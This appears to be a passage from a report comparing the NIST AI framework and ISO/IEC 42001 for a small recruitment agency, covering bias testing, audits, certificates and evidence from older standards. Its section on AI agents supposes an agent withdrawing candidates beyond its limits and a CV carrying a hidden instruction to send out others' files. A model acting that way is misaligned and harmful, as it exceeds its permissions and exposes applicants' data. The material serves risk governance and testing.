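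The choice of measure could also change the answer. Under MEASURE 2.11, the Playbook names "demographic parity" and "equal opportunity" as possible metrics but doesn't define them there. Demographic parity, which the manager used, compares the share of all men shortlisted with the share of all women shortlisted. Equal opportunity compares the shares among qualified applicants only. Suppose a recruiter reads all 400 CVs and judges that 100 men and 73 women, including everyone on the shortlist, meet the requirements. The tool then shortlisted 60% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, so there is no gap by this measure. This result isn't conclusive either, because the recruiter's judgments may have the same biases as the tool's output.

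The manager would also need to talk to the vendor, and the actions under MEASURE 2.11 don't mention vendors. Govern and Manage each have a category on third parties, so the manager would have to look there, although NIST designed each category to stand alone so that readers could avoid such searches. Good questions for the vendor would be specific:

- Has it compared shortlisting rates for men and women, in which occupations, and on how many applicants?
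- Did it train the tool on employers' past hiring decisions?
- Does a career break or part-time work lower an applicant's score?
- Did it change the tool during the quarter?

Someone who has never seen a model use a proxy for a person's sex might not think to ask about career breaks, even though the answer could explain more than another p-value would.

The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* gives more definite guidance than NIST's framework. A state agency that works through it should end up with fairness metrics and thresholds for evaluating vendors, and with monitoring procedures. Being definite is easier for Virginia than for NIST because Virginia writes for one government under one set of laws.

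The recruitment agency already has some of the expertise the Playbook calls for. NIST recommends bringing in people who know the context of use to investigate large differences, and a recruiter knows at least as well as any statistician why warehouse and nursing vacancies attract different CVs. For the rest, the manager could pay a statistician for half a day. A general-purpose chatbot could also do the arithmetic and explain both conventions, so the missing knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle than it was when NIST published the framework in January 2023. But the manager still has to know to ask a second question when the result is 0.07.

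### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images or other content, so it applies to the agency's chatbot. The profile lists twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. The right-hand column below applies them to the chatbot.

| Risk in the Profile | What it could mean for the candidate chatbot |
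|---|---|
| Confabulation | It invents a salary or a visa rule |
| Data privacy | It reveals one candidate's details to another |
| Harmful bias | It gives vaguer answers to people who write imperfect English |
| Human-AI configuration | Candidates believe they are talking to a recruiter |
| Information integrity | Fraudsters generate convincing fake vacancies in the agency's name |
| Information security | A message tricks it into disclosing stored data |
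| Intellectual property | It copies text from another firm's job adverts |
| Value chain and component integration | The vendor replaces the underlying model without notice |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Unlikely to come up, and mainly for the vendor to prevent |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Possible if a user provokes it |
| Obscene or degrading content | Possible if a user provokes it |
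| Environmental impacts | The agency has little influence over these |

This list is better for a beginner than Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, because most of the names refer to something that can go wrong. The manager could work through it in an hour and find five or six things to try on the chatbot, such as asking it about visas.

The actions are harder to use. There are more than 200, and Dhiman explains that the Profile ties each one to the four functions. Considering 200 of them for fifteen minutes each would take fifty hours. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes the actions as wide-ranging and cautions that they may require experience in organizational governance, AI system design and AI system testing. The agency has some experience in organizational governance but none in designing or testing AI systems.

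### The framework in December 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current. NIST is revising it and will update the Playbook afterwards. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) compares the framework with a set of AI controls that Adrian Saxton maintains on a personal website. The comparison, which Saxton checked on 10 November 2026, still uses version 1.0 and its 72 subcategories.

Part of the revision is political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A note at the top of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes the instruction without mentioning bias testing, so the shortlisting comparison may well survive. But the Playbook also recommends demographically diverse teams and measuring environmental impact, and the Profile lists information integrity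 as a risk. NIST may remove those passages after a small firm has built its procedures around them.

NIST's newer documents also use a different vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 30 September 2026). Existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's landing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A manager who searches for NIST guidance on AI could miss the new documents, or assume that "SI" has nothing to do with a recruitment chatbot.

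NIST is developing a Cyber AI Profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a separate guide to protecting computer systems, to the risks and opportunities of AI. The consultancy KPMG reports that NIST has released a preliminary draft and envisions firms using the profile alongside both the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In May 2026 an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, listed the next draft of the profile as still to come and overlays for generative and agentic AI as expected in the second half of the year.

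NIST's other new profile is for operators of critical infrastructure. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, announced a concept note for it in April 2026. A recruitment agency would have to read three frameworks and their supplements to use all of this, and would gain little from much of it.

### Monitoring after deployment

Both standards cover what happens after a firm starts using an AI system, but the NIST framework is more concrete. Its suggested actions for monitoring systems in production (MEASURE 2.4) include comparing a system's results in use with its results in testing, setting limits that trigger an alert, and checking outputs against the truth once it is known.

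Most of these actions require the test results from before deployment, which the vendor has and the agency doesn't. The agency could make its own baseline instead by running the same fifty old CVs for one vacancy through the tool on the first of each month and checking whether the order changes. If it does, the vendor has probably updated something. This takes an hour a month and no knowledge of machine learning, but the manager has to come up with the idea, because the Playbook's version is written for someone with access to the model's data. NIST has a report on post-deployment monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, that is separate from the framework and Playbook.

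### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own in pursuit of a goal. Suppose the agency replaces its chatbot with an agent that can access the recruiters' mailbox, their calendars and the applicant database. The agent might misread a client's email and withdraw forty candidates from a vacancy overnight. Or an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV for the agent to send out other people's files.

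Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework excludes agents, and their general provisions cover some of what the agency would need to settle.

| What the agency needs to settle | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework and Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is for | Control on intended use, impact assessment | Map |
| Whether it still behaves as intended | Control on monitoring | MEASURE 2.4 |
| What it did last night | Control on event logs | Logging, as a response to alerts |
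| Who can overrule or stop it | Guidance on human oversight | A subcategory under Manage on deactivating systems |
| Whether hidden text can hijack it | Security, as a possible objective | MEASURE 2.7, including simulated attacks |
| Which accounts it may use, and what it may do without approval | No specific control | No specific subcategory |

The gap in the last row is serious because permissions determine how much damage the agent can do. The agency could give the agent its own account, let it read the applicant database but not delete from it, and require a person to approve every rejection. A capable manager could work out these precautions from the general provisions by asking what the worst outcome would be. They are ordinary in information security, but someone who knows only the AI documents might not think of them.

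Dhiman sees a widening gap between agentic AI and the three instruments compared in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, including the EU's AI Act, and notes that people outside NIST have proposed a profile for agentic AI. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* rates the framework as partly covering missing guardrails and not covering rogue agents at all. These ratings are one anonymous writer's judgement, but they agree with the table above.

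NIST has started to fill the gap, but mostly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. The overnight withdrawal of forty candidates could qualify if the agency using the agent had told it never to withdraw anyone. The document mentions deployers in only one sentence, which notes that the practices may also apply to them.

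In November 2026 NIST published two more documents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants the previous May. Future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, so NIST's guidance does not yet specify who should do what if the agency's agent sends out the wrong files. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It could help a security specialist name the hidden-text trick, but the agency would still have to decide what its agent may do.

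The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has gone further by giving its examiners a framework that includes risk tiers for agents, human approval and the risks of relying on vendors. A recruitment agency would need a much shorter version because, unlike a bank, it has no compliance department or visiting examiners.

### Evidence on use

No survey with a known sample seems to show how many small firms use the NIST framework or what they do with it. Adoption percentages that can't be traced to such a survey are best ignored. The framework's users are harder to count than those of ISO/IEC 42001 because nobody has to register, pay or pass an audit to use it. "Use" is also hard to define because organizations are invited to borrow as little of the Playbook as they like, so a firm that copied a single documentation question into its purchasing form could truthfully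 call itself a user.

Dhiman describes the framework as widely adopted and reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline in US agencies and procurement processes. Suppliers who want contracts therefore have a reason to mention the framework, whether or not they have done any testing.

One early anecdote suggests which parts of the framework firms find usable. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quoted a speaker at a panel after the framework's release in 2023, who said that customers were doing well with Govern and that most saw applying Map, Measure and Manage to particular uses as the next step. These were one company's customers, soon after publication, and presumably larger than the agency. Still, the account fits the shortlisting test, since a firm can write a policy without data or statistics but needs them to measure something.

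*Operationalizing Regulations into Code* illustrates how much work it takes to turn the framework into a decision. In it, Quintino, Moura and Calegário (2026) argue that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and several laws are too abstract to help a software team choose a language model. They converted these documents into weighted scores and "knock-out" criteria, which disqualify a model however well it scores otherwise. From the NIST material they derived criteria such as resistance to prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that the applicant put in the CV.

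They then tested two models on 20 scenarios. One, which ran on local machines, scored 7.13 out of 10 overall but failed the prompt-injection criterion, so they ruled it out for high-risk uses. The other, a commercial cloud service, handled 15 scenarios well but left a knock-out criterion on Brazilian data protection unresolved. An overall score alone would have hidden both problems, which is a good argument for the kind of minimum conditions that NIST leaves firms to write themselves.

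The pilot was small, and the three researchers set the weights themselves. They work in a university computing department, so their success shows that specialists can extract usable criteria from the framework. No one has yet tested whether an operations manager could do the same.

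## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tell a customer or a regulator?

Suppose a hospital group hires nurses through the recruitment agency and wants to know whether the agency manages its AI properly. If the agency held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the hospital group's purchasing manager would receive a one-page document that briefly describes what the certificate covers and gives its expiry date. How much the manager can conclude from it depends on what the auditors examined.

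### From scope to recertification

The agency first defines the scope of its AI management system, because the auditors will examine only what falls within that scope. Suppose the scope includes both the CV-ranking tool and the candidate chatbot.

If the agency has already used the NIST framework, it can reuse some of that work. NIST publishes a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but it is awkward to use. According to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), the crosswalk's 281 references all point to the clauses or to the guidance in Annex B, and none point to the controls in Annex A, which the agency needs for its statement of applicability. Once the operations manager knows that the two annexes have matching numbers, it is easy to get from B.9.4 to A.9.4.

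The audit has two stages, according to an outline from KPMG's Swiss company (KPMG, 2025). In Stage I, the auditors review documents such as the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. They also decide whether the agency is ready for the main audit, which it probably isn't if it has never carried out an internal audit.

Stage II tests whether the agency does what its documents describe. An auditor might watch a recruiter reject an applicant, then pick some of last quarter's rejections and check the log to see who opened the CVs. Auditors check only a sample of records. If recruiters left 5% of rejected CVs unopened, a random sample of 20 would miss the problem more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If they left 22% unopened, as in the agency's own internal audit, the chance of missing it would fall below 1%. Auditors are therefore likely to notice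 when staff widely ignore a rule, but they can easily miss occasional violations.

Auditors classify nonconformities as major or minor. If recruiters hardly ever opened the CVs, that would probably be major, because the agency's whole treatment of the risk depends on them doing so. One missing training record would be minor. The agency has to fix a major nonconformity before it can get its certificate, while a credible plan is usually enough for a minor one. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate.

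Auditdata, a Danish software company, has published the certificate it received through this process. LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026) gives 2 April 2026 as the last day of the on-site audit and 9 April as the date of the decision. The certificate is valid for three years, with the first surveillance audit due within the first year. It refers to a statement of applicability dated 12 March, three weeks before the audit ended. A reader can't tell from this how long the company had been using the controls listed in that statement.

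Surveillance audits take place in the first and second years after the certification decision and are usually shorter. In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors examine the whole system again in a recertification audit, which starts a new cycle. If the vendor replaces the ranking model a week after an audit, almost a year may pass before an auditor sees how the agency dealt with it. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime, but only if it learns of the problem.

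A clean audit result is hard to interpret. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported no findings at its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that auditors raised no nonconformities at Dynascale, which sells AI and workforce-management software. Both companies may be well run, but a superficial audit would produce the same result.

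### What auditors must know, and who checks them

For a year and a half, certification bodies had only general rules to follow, which cover audits of any management system. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
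- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits of management systems, in the past five years

One year of AI-related work isn't much, since an auditor could have spent it on fraud detection and know little about how recruiters use rankings. ISO/IEC 42006 partly deals with this by requiring every auditor to know the typical risks in the client's sector. The team as a whole must also understand bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, a lead auditor may count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits. The hospital could therefore be certified by a team whose leader had never taken part in an AI audit before.

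The rules on impartiality are stricter. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its staff can teach public courses if they stick to generic information. During an audit, they can point out opportunities for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions.

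These rules limit how much the agency can learn from its audit. The auditor may be the first person with any experience of AI to read the agency's risk assessment, and can tell the operations manager that the entry on bias isn't valid, but can't explain how to rewrite it. This feedback is useful, and more than the agency gets from the standard itself, but the manager has to work out a better entry alone or pay a consultant for it.

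ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ask the client before the audit whether it has to withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do their job without that information, the audit can't go ahead. The agency has never seen the ranking tool's source code, so its auditors will probably look instead at what the agency asked the vendor and what it did with the answers.

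National accreditation bodies decide whether a certification body is competent. BSI, the British standards body, also certifies firms and is now accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). ANAB publishes the names of applicants and invites comments on them.

Tesseract Academy points out that firms could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about nineteen months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. AWS announced its certificate during that period, in November 2024. Accreditation bodies had assessed the auditors against less specific rules than those in ISO/IEC 42006, though this doesn't mean that the early audits were poor. Accreditation for another standard, such as ISO 9001, doesn't carry over to ISO/IEC 42001, so a customer has to check the certificate's date and which standard the accreditation covers, as well as the certification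 body's name.

### How many certificates there are, and who holds them

The official count of certificates is Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which covers ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. Global ACI is the international association of accreditation bodies. Across all the standards it covers, the survey counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates from accredited bodies on 31 December 2025.

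| Standard | Subject | Valid certificates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001 | Workplace safety | 599,532 |
| All others together, including ISO/IEC 42001 | | About 330,000 |

The number for ISO/IEC 42001 must be a small part of that last row, since the standard was only two years old.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could grow quickly. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021) reported that certificates for ISO 45001 rose by 392% in 2020, two years after ISO published that standard. But many of those firms were switching from an older safety standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no predecessor.

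Companies' own announcements give some idea of who holds the certificates. KPMG International (2025) has one, as do KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. Another accounting firm followed in June, according to Grant Thornton Austria's *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026). Most of the other examples here are companies that sell software. Firms with something to sell are the most likely to issue a press release, so these examples are not a representative sample. Still, many holders seem to be firms that sell AI or give professional advice. A recruitment agency with thirty staff that only buys AI would be unusual among them, and is much more likely to come across a certificate when a vendor shows it one.

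### Four things a reader might conclude

The hospital's purchasing manager could draw at least four conclusions from the agency's certificate, and the audit supports them to very different degrees.

| Conclusion | Did the auditors test it? |
|---|---|
| The agency has a system for managing its AI | Yes |
| Staff follow that system | Yes, but only from samples and at the time of the audit |
| The ranking tool is safe and fair | No. They tested whether the agency assesses the tool's risks and acts on them |
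| The agency obeys the law | No. They tested whether the agency has identified its legal duties and has a process for meeting them |

The agency's comparison of shortlisting rates for men and women shows the difference between the second conclusion and the third. The agency treated the gap as unresolved and planned to add another quarter's data. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the agency had followed its own process. The tool might still be biased against women, and the auditor has no duty to check whether it is.

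ISO/IEC 42006 guards against the third conclusion by requiring every certificate to state that it doesn't authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. LL-C's certificate for Auditdata includes this statement. A mark on the ranking tool would require a separate product-certification scheme, although such a scheme could use the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests.

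Announcements of certificates are often less careful. Dynascale's founders told Isle of Man Today that the result gives clients "independent verification" that the systems handling their data "are governed to the highest international benchmarks". A customer could easily mistake this claim about governance for a claim about the systems themselves.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that an organization has complied with the law, although auditors do consider legal obligations. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know the laws that apply to AI, and an organization unaware of its obligations should fail the audit. Baker McKenzie's *Colombia adopts the first certifiable international standard for AI systems* (2025) says certified organizations can demonstrate "compliance to clients and regulators", which is true if it means compliance with the standard. To determine whether an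 agency discriminated against an applicant, a regulator still has to examine what happened to that applicant.

### How a narrow scope can mislead

The first two conclusions hold only for what the certificate's scope covers. Suppose the agency had certified only its chatbot, because the ranking tool needed more work. The certificate might read "Use of artificial intelligence to answer candidates' questions", and the agency could truthfully put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" at the bottom of every email. But the hospital wants to know why the agency didn't put forward a particular nurse, and the certificate wouldn't cover the ranking tool.

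Auditors can object if the agency leaves the ranking tool out of scope, but they might not succeed. Clause 4.3 requires the agency to consider the requirements of interested parties when it sets the scope, and both the hospital and the rejected nurse would care most about the ranking tool. But the agency only has to consider those requirements, and may still exclude the tool.

Certificate scopes vary a good deal. AWS's first certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer who used a different AWS service to analyse images could conclude little from it. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which makes software for customer-loyalty schemes, certified the management system for one product portfolio. Dynascale told Isle of Man Today that it had extended its "certified practices" to newer products, including a compliance platform. Using the same practices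 for a newer product may be sensible, but it doesn't put that product inside the scope that the auditors examined.

Auditdata's broad scope covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, as well as consulting and internal processes. A customer who buys a product with an AI feature might still be unsure whether that feature counts as "use of AI to support" the product, and would have to ask.

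The statement of applicability can further narrow what the certificate covers. An agency could include the ranking tool in its scope but exclude the control on suppliers. The certificate gives the version of the statement but doesn't list its controls, so the hospital would learn about the exclusion only by asking for the statement.

### The legal position in December 2026

#### European Union

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to support particular EU laws. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status under the AI Act.

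Although ISO (2023) has been approved as a European standard, having "EN" on its certificate still gives a firm no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN, a European standards body, approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Those countries include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, where the AI Act isn't national law, and the European foreword doesn't mention the Act.

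Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. European standards bodies have drafted a standard for such systems, prEN 18286, which is separate from ISO/IEC 42001. If the Commission cites the final version, the vendor of the ranking tool could use it to show compliance with Article 17. The agency would benefit only indirectly, because Article 17 applies to providers.

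As a deployer, the agency will have its own duties from December 2027, such as following the vendor's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the tool and keeping its logs. Work on ISO/IEC 42001 should help it prepare, but a certificate won't replace the logs if a regulator asks for them. A certificate also doesn't protect a firm that uses a prohibited system. Dhiman notes that those prohibitions have mostly applied since February 2025.

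#### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's repealed law offered a defence to a firm that found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise followed a recognized framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001. That defence ended with the repeal, and the replacement law may not contain an equivalent, so a firm in Colorado would benefit from asking a lawyer before paying for a certificate mainly as legal protection.

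The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, takes a similar approach. It prohibits certain uses of AI, including uses intended to discriminate unlawfully. As enacted, it protects a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the firm also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. The act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard would presumably qualify.

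The Texas law doesn't require a certificate. A certified firm could use its certificate as evidence that it complied with a framework, but it would also have to show that its review found the violation. The Generative AI Profile is a slightly odd choice for the agency, because the agency's most serious risk comes from a tool that ranks CVs and may not be generative.

### The certificate as a market signal

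The best argument for the certificate is that it saves customers work. If the hospital uses forty agencies and needs two days a year to question each one about AI, questioning them all would take eighty working days a year, so it probably won't ask. With certification, one competent auditor examines each agency and every client can use the result. Airship (2026), which sells customer-experience software, advertises its certificate partly as a way to "streamline procurement". IAF CertSearch, an online database of certificates, lets customers check certificates for free and alerts them when one expires or a certification body suspends or withdraws it.

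A certificate can also be informative because it costs careless agencies more than careful ones. Suppose a certificate brings an agency €15,000 of extra profit over three years. A careful agency already reads its CVs and keeps records, so certification costs it €10,000. A careless one would have to retrain its recruiters and change how they work, at a cost of €25,000. Only the careful agency applies, so the hospital can tell the two apart even if neither learns anything from the standard.

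The certificate distinguishes careful firms from careless ones only if passing is considerably harder for the careless ones. If a consultant charges the careless agency €12,000 for a full set of documents and audit coaching for its staff, both agencies will apply and the certificate will no longer distinguish them. These figures are invented, and there seems to be no data on what careful and careless firms pay. AI also lacks a measure of results like injury rates, which researchers can compare between certified and uncertified workplaces.

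The firm also chooses and pays its certification body, which therefore has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certification bodies from consulting for their clients but still lets clients choose and pay them. A careful agency with thirty staff may decide it can't afford a certificate. While so few firms have one, the hospital would be wrong to treat its absence as a bad sign.

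Checking a certificate also takes more work than it should. In August 2026 Tesseract Academy searched the public register of UKAS and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI had announced its accreditation. CertSearch doesn't let users list all the certificates from one certification body. Tesseract Academy sells checks of this kind, so it has an interest in describing them as difficult, but the advice it gives away is sensible. A customer should ask for:

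- the certificate number
- the name of the certification body, who accredited it and when it gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001
- the statement of applicability, or at least the list of excluded controls

These requests take one email. They reduce the saving in search costs, but not by much compared with two days of questions.

### Rewards for learning and rewards for passing

A customer who gives preference to certified suppliers rewards them for passing the audit. The agency could respond by improving how its recruiters use the ranking tool, but it could pass more easily by choosing a narrow scope or writing vague rules, because it sets many of the requirements that auditors check. If its rule is "recruiters open every CV before rejecting it", an auditor can find eleven that nobody opened, but the same auditor would struggle to find a breach of "recruiters use rankings responsibly".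 A good auditor would challenge the vague rule, but the agency has little reason to volunteer the specific one. Interviews about ISO 9000, the family of quality standards, suggest that some firms prepare for audits the way students cram for exams.

The Texas defence creates a better incentive, at least in theory, because a firm benefits from looking for its own violations and finding one. But a firm that suspects it has broken the law may still prefer not to put that in writing, particularly if it doubts that a court will accept its compliance with the framework as "substantial".

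The hospital could create a similar incentive without any law. Besides requesting the certificate, it could ask what problem the agency's own checks found most recently and how the agency responded. An agency that describes the unopened CVs on Mondays, the second recruiter it added and the next quarter's count has given better evidence than one that reports no problems. This works only if the hospital doesn't then drop the agency for admitting the problem.

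## Do organizations improve after adopting a management standard?

Nobody seems to have used a comparison group to test whether organizations manage AI better after adopting ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. Most of the evidence on the effects of management standards comes from older standards for quality, workplace safety and the environment, where researchers can count business failures, injuries and toxic waste.

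### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a researcher finds that workplaces with a safety certificate have 6 injuries a year per 100 workers and that workplaces without one have 9.5. It is tempting to conclude that the certificate prevents 3.5 injuries. But the researcher also needs to know how the two groups compared before any of them had a certificate. The invented figures might be:

| | Before | After | Fall |
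|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that certify | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Workplaces that don't | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between them | 2 | 3.5 | |

Of the final gap of 3.5, 2 existed beforehand. This is the selection effect: safer workplaces were more likely to certify. The remaining 1.5 is the estimated treatment effect. Looking only at the certified workplaces would also give the wrong answer, because their injuries fell by 2, but injuries fell by 0.5 elsewhere without any certificate, perhaps because machines became safer. Economists call the calculation difference-in-differences, since it subtracts one change from another:

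(8 − 6) − (10 − 9.5) = 1.5

A customer choosing a supplier would care about the whole 3.5. A firm deciding whether to adopt the standard should care about the 1.5.

The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had certified. Under that assumption, the certifying workplaces would have gone from 8 to 7.5 without certification, so certification cut their injuries by 1.5 out of 7.5, or 20%. Nobody can observe that 7.5, and it could be wrong if a workplace applied for its certificate after an unusually bad year. If its normal rate was 7, injuries would probably have fallen to about 6.5 anyway, and the true effect would be only 0.5. A new director might also replace the old machines and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the machines.

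Researchers try to reduce these problems by matching each adopter with a similar organization that didn't adopt the standard and comparing the two. They can also check whether the two groups were following similar trends in the years before adoption.

### Quality management in California

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied what happened to companies and their employees after the companies adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard. They used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each company's likelihood of adopting the standard from its industry, region, sales, payroll, workforce and injury record, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt.

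Adopters went out of business far less often than non-adopters. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but total injury costs did not.

The study is unusually relevant to a small firm because the typical adopter in its matched sample had about 25 employees, close to the size of the recruitment agency (Levine and Toffel, online appendix).

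The difference in survival is too large to credit entirely to the standard. In one of the appendix's models, adopters' risk of going out of business was about a twentieth of the risk at matched companies. In absolute terms, adoption was associated with a chance of survival about 4.5 percentage points higher. Better quality procedures could hardly prevent nineteen out of twenty business failures. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that owners who expect to close within a year don't seek certification. Levine and Toffel checked for this by comparing credit ratings and records of paying bills on time, and found the two groups similar. But an owner may know about a lost client or a planned retirement long before it affects the firm's credit rating.

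The injury result has a different weakness. In the years before adoption, injury rates had risen by roughly 16% at the adopters and fallen by about 4% at the matched companies. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.06), but if it is real, the two groups were already on different trends, and part of the adopters' later decline could be a return to normal.

Better business results also don't show that an organization learned anything. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the US* (2005) reports that companies' financial performance improved significantly after their first certificate. The size and timing of the improvement depended on the control group, but after three years it was clear with every control group used. A certificate can raise sales even if the firm works exactly as before, because some customers require one.

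### Workplace safety

Injuries are a better test because a firm can't reduce them by impressing its customers. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace safety before ISO 45001, which drew on it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined confidential 1995–2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

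Viswanathan and colleagues found both a selection effect and a treatment effect. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. Certification reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%, based on matching and difference-in-differences. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

This is probably the best evidence that a management standard can change what happens to people and not just what firms write down. It also supports using certificates as assurance, since buyers who prefer certified suppliers will get safer ones on average. But the average is a weak guide to any particular supplier, because certified firms differ in how seriously they implement a standard. The estimate also can't fully separate the effect of the standard from that of a wider safety campaign a company started at the same time.

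A study of 211 large manufacturers listed on US stock markets gives some idea of why safety improved. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) compared three theories. If a certificate only reassures customers, sales should rise while safety and productivity stay the same. If safety rules disrupt production, productivity and profits should fall. If certification gives a firm better control over its processes, all of these should improve. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved, which fits the third theory best. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations and little slack, where one mistake can quickly cause others.

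Lo and colleagues also point out that most firms already had their own safety management system before they sought this certificate. For those firms, the standard improved or replaced an existing system. The recruitment agency has no earlier system for managing AI, so it has more to gain, but it also has nobody who has run one.

#### A small study from Iran

Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, found no reliable effect. They compared three certified manufacturers with three uncertified ones in the same Iranian province, using injury records from 1999 to 2009. At two of the certified companies the injury rate barely changed. At the third it averaged 15.9 injuries per 100 employees up to certification and 4.9 afterwards, which looks like a great success until one reads the yearly figures:

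| Year | Injuries per 100 employees |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 20.3 |
| 2000 | 18.5 |
| 2001 | 15.9 |
| 2002 (certified) | 9.4 |
| 2003 | 6.2 |
| 2004 | 6.3 |

The rate was already falling before the company got its certificate. The standard may still have caused some of that fall, because a company has to set up its safety system before an auditor can certify it. But the improvement may also have begun for other reasons, and one company is too little evidence to tell.

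The study is too small to contradict the American result. One of the certified companies averaged between eight and nine injuries a year, and the annual count ranged from 3 to 18. A 20% reduction there would have prevented fewer than two injuries a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments didn't report all their injuries, perhaps deliberately, and especially after certification. Such underreporting would make a standard look more effective than it is. This problem affects larger studies too. The American data also depend on employers' records, so a certified workplace that became more reluctant to record injuries would appear to have become safer.

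#### Selection can work in both directions

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2018) analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms in Spain and found that certification was more common in industries with more accidents, such as construction and metalworking. Across 51 industries, the correlation between the share of certified firms and the rate of minor accidents was 0.63.

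This finding is compatible with that of Viswanathan and colleagues, although it seems to be the opposite. Builders may be more likely than accountants to seek a safety certificate, while careful builders are more likely to seek one than careless builders. In the Spanish construction industry, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186. Across all industries the figures were much closer, at 54 and 62, partly because so many of the certified firms did dangerous work. A comparison of certified and uncertified AI users could be misleading in the same way if certificates became most common in recruitment or lending, where mistakes do the most harm.

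The survey can't show whether certification made the Spanish builders safer, because it covered each firm only once. The certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. After allowing for industry and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues still found slightly fewer minor accidents at certified firms, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation. Fatal accidents were more frequent at certified firms, mostly because of mining and manufacturing firms. Deaths are so rare that a few firms could account for the difference.

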